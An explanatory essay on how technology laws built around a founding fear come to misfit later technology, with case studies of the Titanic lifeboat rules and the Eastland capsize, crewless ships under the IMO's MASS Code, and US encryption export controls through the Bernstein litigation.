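# How laws written around a founding fear misfit the technologies that come later

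## How a fear gets written into a law, and why the law stays

Legislatures often regulate a technology soon after an accident, a crime or a military threat has alarmed the public. Officials need a clear test for when the law applies, so its drafters pick something anyone can check, such as a weight, a speed or a name on a list. Sometimes the test stays the same after the technology changes. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* reports that by 1905 many American states had made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour. Legislators thought the young operators were at risk. Children now ride alone in elevators that go several times faster and are operated by pressing a button.

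The *founding fear* of a law is the specific event or threat that its drafters set out to prevent, according to the record of how the law was made. For the elevator laws, it was an injury to a young operator. The *trigger* is the feature that decides whether the law applies. The elevator laws had two, the operator's age and the car's speed. Speed was also a *proxy*, a measurable feature that drafters use as the trigger because the harm itself is hard to measure. The *misfit* is the gap, once the technology has changed, between what a law covers and the harm its drafters wanted to prevent. A law is *over-inclusive* when it covers things that do not pose the harm, and *under-inclusive* when it misses things that do. The old elevator rule would be over-inclusive if an inspector today counted a child pressing the button as an operator.

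Drafters accept rules that only roughly fit their aims because those rules are easier to apply. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, discusses a stock example from legal philosophy, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A council that wants quiet could ban disturbing noise instead. That would fit its aim better, but every visitor and constable would have to judge what counts as disturbing. "No vehicles" is crude but easy to apply, and the council makes that trade-off based on the vehicles it knows. If someone then invents a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, or a noisy one that hovers above the grass, the trade-off no longer makes sense, even though the council made no mistake.

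### Four kinds of trouble

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds, with examples from railways, medicine and computing.

1. *A need for special laws.* Cars on public roads called for traffic rules.
2. *Uncertainty.* A law that gave custody to a child's "mother" became unclear once in vitro fertilization allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child.
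3. *Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules.* Courts admitted certain business records as evidence only if they were the original entries, a test that constantly overwritten computer records could not meet.
4. *Obsolescence.* The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 compensated copyright owners for copying onto digital tape, and people then did most of their copying over the internet.

Obsolescence is one form of misfit. A law can become obsolete because people stop doing what it regulates, as with digital tape, because enforcement becomes too expensive, or because the reason for the rule has gone. Radio is an example of the last. Before Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, stations interfered with one another so badly that people feared listeners would soon hear nothing but noise. The only remedy engineers had then was to put each signal on its own frequency, but from the 1940s they developed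 ways for several transmitters to share one. Bennett Moses allows that exclusive rights to a frequency may still be good policy, but their defenders now need a different argument from the one that persuaded Congress.

Under-inclusion is often harder to notice, since nothing happens to the people the law misses. US federal gun law regulates the sale and transfer of firearms. It largely doesn't cover people who make a gun for their own use, which mattered little when making one took expensive tools and skill. As Crootof and Ard (2021) point out in *Structuring Techlaw*, 3D printers made guns easier to make while the statute stayed the same.

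### Why the law stays

*Fossilization* occurs when a rule stays in force unchanged after the conditions that justified its trigger have gone. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Roberta Romano (2014) gives an account of how this happens in banking, arguing that major American financial laws follow a pattern so regular that she calls it an "Iron Law".

The process begins with a crisis, which forces Congress to act while nobody yet knows much about what went wrong. Legislators who want re-election find action easier to explain than waiting. With no time to design a remedy, Congress adopts an existing one, usually from advocates who had been promoting it for other reasons. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of accounting scandals, required independent audit committees, which supporters had been promoting for some time. The borrowed remedy has flaws,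 and a fast-changing market exposes more of them. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, for example, the Dodd-Frank Act pushed trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) through exchanges to reduce risk, but the change turned out to increase risk for pension funds because of how exchanges handle collateral. Congress then finds the law very hard to revise or repeal, and the next crisis adds more law on top of it.

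Such laws last mainly because they are hard to repeal. A repeal must pass both chambers and get the president's signature, or else win a supermajority in each chamber to override a veto. The original law had to meet the same requirements, but the emergency helped it pass. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, calls repeal "extremely arduous". Congress took decades to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act's 1933 separation of commercial from investment banking, despite wide agreement that it had problems. It took eleven years to make fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and eight to exempt only the smallest firms from one of the auditing requirements in Sarbanes-Oxley.

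Agencies could in principle update the rules instead, since Congress leaves much of the detail to them, but they rarely have the time. Romano reports that four years after Dodd-Frank, agencies had missed 45% of the Act's 280 rulemaking deadlines, all of which had passed. They had yet to propose nearly a quarter of the 398 rules it called for, let alone revise them. Rules must also survive court challenges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, spent well over a decade on a rule about shareholders' access to company ballots, and a federal appeals court struck it down because the cost-benefit analysis was inadequate. Administrative lawyers call this build-up of procedure "ossification", and Dickinson thinks it does the most damage where the technology moves fastest.

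Regulated firms do not always want relief, either. In its own assessment of the consumer privacy law it passed in 2018, California expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson cites this to argue that technology rules tend to protect established companies. A large company that has already paid to comply has less to gain from repeal than a newcomer, and may welcome the barrier to competitors.

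Romano's theory about banks carries over to machines only in part, and she gives the main reason for caution herself. Central bankers and bank supervisors negotiated the international capital rules known as Basel II between 1998 and 2004. They had expertise and time, and no crisis in their own banks was forcing them to act. Their rules still encouraged banks across the world to buy large amounts of the same mortgage assets, which then collapsed together. So haste cannot be the whole explanation, and a calm regulator can also set a number that the market makes wrong. The law professor John Coffee disputes Romano's diagnosis for a different reason. He argues that the public interest prevails in emergency legislation, and that the financial industry would capture any later review. Romano proposes a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

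Not every outdated rule lasts. American judges altered the business-records test to admit computer printouts. The federal rule on what parties must disclose before a trial, written in the 1930s, listed things like "documents, papers, books"; a 1970 amendment added computer data. Neither change needed a new act of Congress, which is probably much of the reason they happened. A number written into the statute itself is much harder to change.

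### Late laws and laws that were on time

A misfit law arrives on time but is written for a different technology from the one it ends up governing. Most complaints about law and technology concern the *pacing problem* instead, in which innovation outruns legislatures and agencies and the law arrives late or not at all. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act for the copying machines of its day. In 1998 it banned trafficking in tools that unlock copyrighted works, and according to Crootof and Ard, its members were picturing a physical "black box" for pirates. The boxes never appeared. Hackers posted decryption code on the internet, and the first court to hear a case under the ban had to decide whether a law written for devices was now restricting speech, a question nobody in Congress had considered. The court upheld the ban.

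The difference matters because legislatures should act sooner if laws come too late, but acting sooner makes misfit worse, since drafters have seen less of the technology when they choose the trigger. Mark Fenwick and his co-authors, whom Dickinson quotes, describe the dilemma as a choice between "reckless action" and "paralysis".

### The case for general law

Dickinson argues in his 2026 article that legislatures can escape this bind by mostly no longer writing laws about particular technologies. Existing law on negligence, fraud, contract and defamation applies to what one person does to another, whatever the tool. He tests the idea on a chatbot that produces a false and damaging statement about somebody. Liability for defamation depends on publication and fault, and has never required a human author, so it can apply even though no person wrote the statement. In 1983 a Georgia court needed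 only ordinary libel law to deal with a phone book that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

He has an argument from ignorance as well, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write a good detailed rule, legislators would need to know how thousands of people use a technology and what risks each would accept. Much of that knowledge exists only in those people's heads, and some of it does not exist until they have tried the thing out. A general standard leaves the detail for later. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed needs no revision when brakes improve, while a posted limit may. (Most drivers prefer the posted limit, as Dickinson concedes. Montana's experiment with a reasonableness standard lasted from 1995 to 1998.)

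The weakness of litigation is its timing. Dickinson himself calls it "retrospective", meaning that a court acts only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a misprinted slogan. But Crootof and Ard, writing five years earlier about wait-and-see regulation in general, argued that some risks are so probable, significant or irreversible that caution should come first. They also noted that if regulators wait, the people a technology injures have to organize and push for a rule, and they are often scattered and have less influence than the people who profit from the technology.

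The history of elevators supports Dickinson's argument less than he suggests. The 1905 treatise that records the age-and-speed laws also records technology-specific statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, and elevators still have both. General law did not help a New York man who fell into an elevator shaft through an open door. He lost his negligence case in 1880 because no evidence showed how the door had come to be open. A law requiring automatic doors addresses that danger before anyone is hurt and has to prove fault.

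General wording can become outdated too. Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, but home video recorders and then streaming produced disputes that its drafters had not foreseen. Bennett Moses explains why, using rules about car brakes as an example. A law could require one particular braking system, but that would exclude better ones. It could instead require cars to stop within a set distance, which treats all brakes equally but is unfair to a future car that avoids collisions by other means. More general rules allow more inventions, but a rule as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life" gives manufacturers no guidance. She concludes that drafting alone cannot solve the problem, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules.

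Reasonable care, the central standard in negligence law, is a very general rule. It works because courts decide what it requires case by case, after people have been injured. So the choice between general law and a specific statute depends heavily on how bad the first few injuries are likely to be.

### What counts as a case

A law is a misfit if the record shows the fear that prompted it, a word or number in its text turned that fear into a rule, and the technology later changed so that the rule's trigger no longer matched the harm. The mismatch must also have left somebody worse off. Laws on ships, encryption, drones, genetic engineering, computer intrusion and automated calls are all candidates.

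The test leaves out laws that missed their target from the start. Dodd-Frank made companies report on minerals from conflict zones, which, as Romano says, had no connection with the financial crisis. The test also leaves out laws that became outdated because opinions changed, rather than technology. In 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, supposedly for their health, and some of the women complained that the real aim was to give their jobs to men.

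The cases that pass the test are all failures, so they cannot show how often laws fail. Old law works for most new technology without anyone noticing. A car with electric windows is still a vehicle, Bennett Moses observes, although most traffic rules are older than the windows. She also retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he found no law of churns. A law that works can even look neglected. If every builder obeys a ban on lead paint, as Crootof and Ard point out, there is nothing to enforce, but the ban may still be the only thing keeping a cheaper, poisonous product off the walls. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to start from all the technology laws of some period, including those nobody has complained about.

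## Lifeboats after the Titanic and ships without crews

The *Titanic* had more lifeboats than British law required when it sank in April 1912, but they could hold only 1,178 of the 2,201 people aboard. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume, regardless of how many people it carried. After the disaster, governments began to base the requirement on the number of people instead. This addressed the shortage, but it also encouraged one owner on the Great Lakes to add weight to the top deck of an already unstable ship, which capsized in July 1915, killing 844 people.

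### A table that ended at 10,000 tons

The tonnage rule began as a reform. In 1886 three officials at the Board of Trade, the department that regulated British shipping, found that a steamer could leave for America with 1,200 people and boats for only 216 of them. The next year a House of Commons committee reported that passenger ships should carry enough boats and other gear for everyone, at least in moderate weather. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry reports in *Board of Trade's Administration* that the Board issued a table in 1894 under which the number of boats rose with tonnage. The last row covered ships of "10,000 and upwards" and required 16 boats. Emigrant ships had to carry additional boats or rafts, so a ship like the *Titanic* needed places for 962 people in total.

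The cap hardly mattered in 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons and could lawfully have carried 3,547 people. Tonnage was a proxy for the number of people at risk, and it stopped working once ships outgrew the table, which the Board left unchanged for eighteen years.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, who advised the Board on nautical matters from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry that he had often thought about the table and had decided to keep it. He argued that the Atlantic crossing was the safest form of travel in the world, that bigger ships were stronger, and that ships now had wireless. He thought a crew could launch no more than about 16 boats quickly, and that more boats would require more sailors, whom the companies would carry "uselessly across the ocean". He added that many owners already exceeded the legal minimum. Lord Mersey,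 who led the inquiry, found "much force" in these reasons but thought they did not justify the delay in revising the table.

The Board had started to revise the table. In February 1911 its principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have given the *Titanic* enough places for everyone aboard on the night it sank, though he proposed letting ships well divided into watertight compartments carry fewer boats. The Board consulted an advisory committee, which replied that July. The old table was still in force when the ship sank nine months later.

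### Counting people

According to *Remembering The Eastland* (Christensen, 2015), the federal Steamboat Inspection Service sent out a circular in April 1912, within weeks of the sinking, that based lifeboat space on passenger capacity instead of gross tonnage. The United States Senate inquiry recommended lifeboats for every passenger and crew member. Mersey also wanted the number of lifeboats to depend on the number of people aboard, although he would have accepted rafts for some of them.

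British shipowners objected to the rules that the Board of Trade then drafted. Hansard (1912), the record of debates in Parliament, has a speech from October of that year by a member who spoke for the owners of nine-tenths of British tonnage. He said that the 1894 rules already provided places for everyone on 90% of the ships in the foreign passenger and emigrant trade. His larger complaint was that the draft rules would put a great many lifeboats, weighing around two tons each, on the top deck. He warned that some ships would become unsafe in a heavy sea unless their owners loaded iron into the bottom, and that those ships could then not cover their costs. The owners had money at stake, but he was right that weight on the top deck makes a ship less stable.

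Delegates to an international conference in London adopted the first convention on the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on January 20, 1914. Its lifeboat rules soon reached American law through the Seamen's Act, which President Wilson signed on March 4, 1915. A congressional committee explained that it had taken the rules for ocean-going ships substantially from the convention and had modified them for coastal routes and the Great Lakes (quoted on an October 1915 page in the digital archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, 1915).

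The U.S. law *An Act To promote the welfare of American seamen* (1915) barred passenger steamers on routes far from shore from carrying more people than their boats and rafts could hold. Between mid-May and mid-September, lake steamers needed places for only half the people aboard, and rafts or collapsible boats could supply up to three-fifths of those places. For routes over water too shallow to cover all of a ship's decks, Congress left the number to inspectors, presumably because people could stay on a ship that had settled on the bottom. Congress had in mind the *Titanic*, which sank slowly in deep water, and the Act contained no stability test.

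A. A. Schantz, vice president of a Great Lakes steamship company, had told the Senate Commerce Committee in December 1913 that the bill would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one on the lakes to capsize. He predicted that some would "turn 'turtle'".

### The Eastland

The *Eastland*, an excursion steamer finished in 1903, was the only passenger ship built by a Michigan yard that usually made freighters. It was long, narrow and shallow so that it could be fast and still enter small harbors. Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, reports that after the designers had calculated its stability, the yard apparently cut 60 feet from the length and added a passenger deck. Nobody tested the result. Ballast tanks in the hull helped keep the ship upright, but they had no gauges, and the engineers estimated how full they were from how long the pumps had run. In July 1904 the ship leaned so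 far to both sides that it nearly capsized.

Local inspectors used their own judgment to decide how many passengers the ship could carry. They allowed 2,800 at first, raised the limit to 3,300 in June 1904, and lowered it to 2,800 again after the near-capsize. A Cleveland inspector, Captain Nelson, later took a trip on the ship with more than 2,300 newsboys, nearly all of whom climbed to the top deck. The Marine Review (1915), a shipping trade journal, reported his testimony that he had concluded it was a good boat. After the 1912 circular, the number of lifeboats also limited the number of passengers, and for the 1913 season the limit fell from 2,200 to 2,000.

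In the spring of 1915 the owners of the *Eastland* had concrete laid over rotting wood on two decks; estimates of its weight run from 30 to nearly 60 tons. In early July they added three lifeboats and six rafts, together weighing 10 to 14 tons, to the hurricane deck at the top of the ship. When new, the ship had six lifeboats with room for 120 people and was allowed to carry 2,800 passengers. It now had 11 boats and 37 rafts with room for 776. Over the Fourth of July weekend an inspector certified it for 2,570 people, including 70 crew.

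On the morning of July 24 the ship was docked in the Chicago River, loading employees of the Western Electric company and their families for a picnic across the lake. Just after seven, with a full load of 2,500 passengers, it began to lean away from the dock. Twice in twenty minutes the chief engineer shifted ballast to bring it back from a lean of 10 to 15 degrees. The third time it kept leaning, and at about 30 degrees water came in through hatches and open portholes. Soon after passing 45 degrees the ship rolled onto its side in about 20 feet of water, still tied to the dock.

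The disaster killed 841 passengers and three of the crew. Twenty-two families lost every member. Nobody had time to launch a lifeboat. According to a Washington dispatch in The Marine Review, as the ship leaned, the lifeboats slid out of place and swept people into the river.

### Why weight high on a ship matters

When a ship leans, its underwater shape changes and the upward push of the water moves toward the lower side. The line of that push crosses the ship's centerline at a point called the metacenter. If the metacenter is above the ship's center of gravity, the push rolls the ship back upright, and if it is below, the ship rolls further. The distance between the two points is the *metacentric height*. As Titanicology, a website of technical studies on the *Titanic*, explains, a ship with a small metacentric height is "tender" and rolls slowly. Passengers find a slow roll comfortable,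 so designers had a reason to keep the metacentric height small.

Adding weight above a ship's center of gravity raises that center by the added weight times its height above the old center, divided by the ship's new total weight. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of the *Eastland*, and assume a ship of 2,000 tons.

- Twelve tons of boats and rafts, 25 feet above the center of gravity, raise it by 12 × 25 ÷ 2,012, or 0.15 feet. That is a little under two inches.
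- Forty-five tons of concrete, 8 feet above it, raise it by 45 × 8 ÷ 2,045, or 0.18 feet. That is a little over two inches.

The historian George Hilton gives two to four feet as the usual metacentric height for such a ship when fully loaded, so two inches would normally be trivial. But *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports that changes to the *Eastland* had left it with a metacentric height of four inches.

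The same imaginary ship shows how little that is. For small leans, the weight of the people who move sideways, times the distance they move, equals the ship's weight times its metacentric height times the tangent of the angle. If each person weighs 150 pounds and moves 20 feet across the deck, about 470 people would have to move to hold the ship at a 10-degree lean with a metacentric height of two feet, but only 78 with a height of four inches. A real calculation would also have to allow for water sloshing in half-full ballast tanks, which makes a ship even less stable.

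### How far the lifeboats were to blame

Popular accounts often say that the lifeboat law sank the *Eastland*. Lochbaum's *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*, which uses the ship's name for safety measures that reduce safety, is wrong that the owners added boats to comply with new laws. It is also wrong that they ended up with places for everyone aboard, since there were 776 places for 2,570 people.

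The Seamen's Act did not yet apply either, although its text left some doubt. One section put the Act into effect for American ships eight months after passage, which Kennedy's *The Seamen's Act* (1916) gives as November 4, 1915. Another section dated the lifeboat rules from July 1. *What the New Shipping Law May Cost American Shipping* (1915), published in The Marine Review that May, reported that nobody was sure which date counted. The *Eastland*'s certificate suggests that inspectors used the later one. Under the Act's summer rule for open-lake routes, the ship's 776 places would have allowed at most 1,552 people aboard, but the inspector approved about a thousand more.

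The law still affected what the owners did. Christensen explains that they expected it to cut their passenger numbers, so they bought boats early to raise the limit while they could. The 1912 circular let them carry more passengers if they carried more boats. The higher limit probably did more harm than the weight of the boats. The new certificate allowed 500 more passengers than the 1913 limit of 2,000, and those passengers would weigh about 37 tons, roughly three times as much as the July boats and rafts.

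The crew's handling of the ballast also contributed to the disaster. In 1904 inspectors had ordered the ship's officers to keep water in the ballast tanks at all times, but an oiler testified that the crew routinely emptied some of them in Chicago harbor and had done so that morning. When the ship leaned, the engineers tried to correct it with only two of the five tanks on each side. The Marine Review, which printed the testimony, also quoted an assistant engineer who had joined the ship two days earlier and knew little about the system. Hilton blamed a poor design that the post-*Titanic* measures had made top-heavy. The Marine Review's *Revision of All Our Maritime Laws by Non-Partisan Experts* (1915) concluded that the cause was probably bad handling of the ballast in a ship known to lean easily. But it held the government fundamentally responsible, because the laws that bound its inspectors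 were full of gaps and contradictions.

The record suggests that the lifeboats reduced the already very small stability margin of a ship that had nearly capsized eleven years before, and that they helped its owners fill it with passengers. Nobody had measured the ship's stability in its final state before that morning, so nobody can say whether it would have stayed upright without the lifeboats.

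The inspectors' lack of power is much clearer. They testified repeatedly that the law did not permit them to examine a ship's stability. Secretary of Commerce William Redfield asked Captain Nelson whether his staff could calculate metacentric heights if the government ordered it. Nelson said they could not. He also said he thought inspectors should have the job.

The case has two different kinds of legal failure. The tonnage table was a misfit in the strict sense, because ships outgrew its last row. The passenger-count rule was not out of date in 1915, and the *Eastland* was an old ship, but the rule had been too narrow from the start. It dealt with what happens to people after a ship begins to sink and did not cover whether the ship would stay upright. The dispatch in *The Marine Review*, whose writer opposed the Act, made the same criticism, calling the law "mute" on fire and capsizing.

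Within two weeks Chicago required the missing stability tests on large lake steamers. At the first one, workers loaded 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each onto the *Christopher Columbus* and moved them to one side, and the ship leaned 12 degrees. In 1917 Congress gave senior federal inspectors control over increases in passenger numbers. The board of naval architects that investigators had recommended took much longer, but all the investigators' recommendations eventually became federal law or regulation.

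### The radio watch

Mersey's inquiry also recommended that every foreign-going passenger ship have a wireless set and enough trained operators to work it day and night. Congress already accepted radio in place of some lifeboat equipment. Under the Seamen's Act, North Atlantic passenger steamers with a radiotelegraph did not need masts, sails and compasses in every lifeboat.

When the only receiver was a person with headphones, a round-the-clock watch by operators was the best way to make sure someone heard a call for help. Ships now use the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which combines satellites with digital radio alerts. The purpose of the watch has lasted much better than the method. The newer rules also need updating. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a ship certification company, notes that the system has had two approved satellite services since January 2020. In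 May 2026, regulators amended the SOLAS rules to clarify that safety messages must go out over all approved services. The amendment takes effect in 2028.

### Rules that expect somebody aboard

Some cargo ships can now sail for part or all of a voyage with nobody on the bridge, and a few with nobody aboard. The lifeboat rule suits these ships fairly well because it is based on the number of people aboard, so it would not require boats on an empty ship, as a table based on tonnage would.

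Other rules are harder to apply to ships without crews. The international collision regulations require every ship to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, much as aviation rules require a drone pilot to see the drone. The collision regulations also depend on someone recognizing other ships' lights, shapes and horn signals. Manning rules set a minimum crew. Anchors, towing gear and fire equipment are usually designed to be operated by hand.

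The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that oversees SOLAS, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026. In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO describes the Code as covering cargo ships that run by remote control or make decisions without human intervention. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tons. The Code can apply to a single function, such as navigation, on a ship that still has a crew. Owners must assess the risks before they get approval, and remote control centers on shore need their own certificates.

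The MASS Code is a *goal-based rule*, meaning it states the result to be achieved and leaves the means open. Its overall goal is that a crewless ship should be as safe as a conventional one. At the same meeting the IMO also wrote some very specific rules, such as one requiring that the equipment crews use for practice launches of free-fall lifeboats be able to bear six times its calculated maximum load. A surveyor can check that with arithmetic, but checking a goal takes more judgment, as Bennett Moses's brake example suggested, and usually more institutions. For the construction of oil tankers and bulk carriers, the IMO already sets goals, private certifying bodies write detailed building rules to meet them, and IMO auditors check those rules.

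The new approach extends to the lookout duty. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) appeared before the final text was public, but it describes a draft from February. The draft kept the collision regulations and added a duty for the ship's navigation system to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation", but it set no specific standard for hearing. Most autonomous systems cannot yet interpret horn signals or a spoken call over the radio, so a system could detect ships very well and still miss a warning that any deckhand would understand.

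This is one practical reason for keeping seafarers in charge of some duties. Other reasons involve manual work in bad conditions. Before an anchor can drop, somebody normally has to release the hook that holds the chain and work the brake. If a ship loses power, its crew catches a line from the tug and hauls the heavy towing cable aboard. The draft Code requires crewless ships to do both jobs by machine or remote control, and suppliers will need years to develop the equipment.

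Seafarers also have jobs to protect, as they did in 1915. The Seamen's Act required each lifeboat to have trained men and most of the crew to understand their officers' orders. Kennedy noted that people who claimed to speak for American seamen praised the Act, while those trying to build up the merchant fleet condemned it. Chalmers had regarded extra hands like these as useless passengers, and they are of use only when a ship sinks.

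Under the MASS Code, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from an office on shore, and must be able to intervene. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis based on a late draft, thinks this duty fits poorly with the Code's own definitions. The draft defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems work without human assistance, yet it requires human oversight and refers to minimum manning aboard. She doubts that any function could be fully autonomous under those terms. She also notes that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution as something that humans cause, which could exclude a spill caused by an autonomous system. That worry seems weaker, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and a company that sends out a crewless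 ship would probably count as an indirect cause of its spills.

The Code took effect on July 1, 2026, but it is voluntary. Governments can try it and report the results during what the IMO calls an experience-building phase. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032, which DNV describes as the earliest date. This nearly reverses the approach of 1912 to 1915, when regulators wrote binding rules soon after a wreck and had little chance to see how owners would respond to them. The trial period is only a partial safeguard, since the IMO can adopt the binding version before that period is complete.

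## Encryption classed as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. The main way around the requirement was to make the key so short that a computer could guess it. The government lifted nearly all of these limits in January 2000, but in March 2015 more than a third of the web's trusted secure servers still accepted the short keys.

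### The fear and the list

The founding fear was that foreign governments would get good encryption and American intelligence agencies could no longer read their messages. It came from a continuing threat rather than a single disaster like the loss of the *Titanic*. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a senior State Department official who said the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets deny the government vital information. The official mentioned battlefields, ships and submarines, then terrorists and drug smugglers.

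The State Department controlled arms exports through the U.S. Munitions List, whose entry for cryptography covered any "software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", regardless of who used it or why. The entry did little harm while the users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that every export of a cryptographic product needed its own license until 1983. The law required the Commerce Department to periodically review its separate, more lenient list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it didn't require anyone to review the Munitions List.

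In 1992, after an agreement with a software trade association, officials let mass-market programs move to the Commerce list if they used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. A 512-bit limit also applied to the public-key method that two computers use to agree on a key. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

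Congress had no part in choosing these numbers. The State Department published them in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, and could change them at any time without asking for public comment. So the difficulty of amending a statute does not explain why the 40-bit limit lasted. Officials presumably kept it because they wanted encryption abroad to stay weak.

### What a key length means

A key is a string of bits (0s and 1s), and the *key length* is the number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys of *n* bits. If a cipher has no flaws to exploit, an attacker has to try the keys one by one and will find the right one, on average, after trying about half of them.

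In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, testing about 830,000 keys a second. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, announced that it had built a machine for under $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second. The machine targeted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. The table gives the time each machine would need to try every key.

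| Key length | Possible keys | Graphics computer, 1996 | EFF machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The machine built by the EFF, a small nonprofit, could search only for DES keys, so its times for 40 and 128 bits only show how long a search at its speed would take. It found the 56-bit key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities, which was somewhat lucky. (Rambus, a chip company, gives the speed as 92 billion keys a second, which makes little difference.) Officials had claimed that decrypting one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers.

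Regulators used key length as a proxy for whether American intelligence could read a message. This worked only while intelligence agencies had enough computing power to try every key and others did not. As computers improved, the 40-bit limit left messages weak enough for a graduate student to read too.

### From submarines to shopping

When officials first relaxed the rules, banks were the main civilian customers for encryption, and they got an exemption that let them use keys of any length. Then people began to shop on the web. Netscape produced two versions of its early web browser. The downloadable version had 40-bit encryption because anybody abroad could download it too. The boxed version for sale in the United States and Canada supported 128-bit encryption.

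American law did not limit the encryption that Americans could use within the country, but most ended up with the weak version because downloading it was much easier than buying the strong one in a box. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew how and cared enough. The Council noted that writing a second version of a program cost fairly little, but selling and supporting two versions cost much more. American software and computer firms made about half their sales abroad, so many sold a single version weak enough to export.

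In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke the encryption on a sample Netscape order form and recovered the made-up customer's name and address. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers for eight days. In a more serious case, a multinational company told the Council that intruders had copied papers and computer files at its customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because the office belonged to a Chinese company.

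The controls also affected programs whose main purpose was not secrecy. Kerberos, which checks the identity of computer users, included a small amount of code for encrypting messages. Most websites that distributed Kerberos removed all its encryption code to avoid the controls, although the identity checks depended on some of it.

### The government lets go, slowly

In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The White House memorandum that ordered the move, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), mentions encryption's growing use to protect privacy and its importance to American business. It also counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

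Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user knowing. Companies had to renew their permission every six months by showing progress. Oddly, the rule let people export encryption code freely in a printed book but not on a floppy disk, so EFF published the design of its DES machine on paper.

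EFF broke a 56-bit key nearly six months before the 56-bit allowance was due to expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration relaxed the 56-bit rules further in 1998 and retreated from its key recovery requirements. On September 16, 1999, it announced that it would allow exports with keys of any length to most customers, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on January 14, 2000.

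Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other nongovernment customers after a technical review. Exporters still needed a license to sell anything but retail products to foreign governments, and the embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea remained. Programmers who published open-source code only had to email the Bureau of Export Administration the code's web address or send it a copy. In October 2000 the Bureau dropped the waiting period and the distinction between government and other customers for the European Union and eight other countries. *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), a revision by the Bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, still covered submission procedures, reporting requirements and license applications.

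### A student asks permission to publish

While the government was relaxing the rules, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging them in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and had asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export the program, an academic paper about the method, or a set of instructions in English. It dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

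The district court held that computer source code is speech that the First Amendment protects. It struck down the State Department's rules and then, in August 1997, the Commerce Department's. The judge put her order on hold two weeks later so that the government could appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision two to one. The majority called the rules a *prior restraint*, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed contrary to national security or foreign policy, and the majority thought this left them "boundless discretion".

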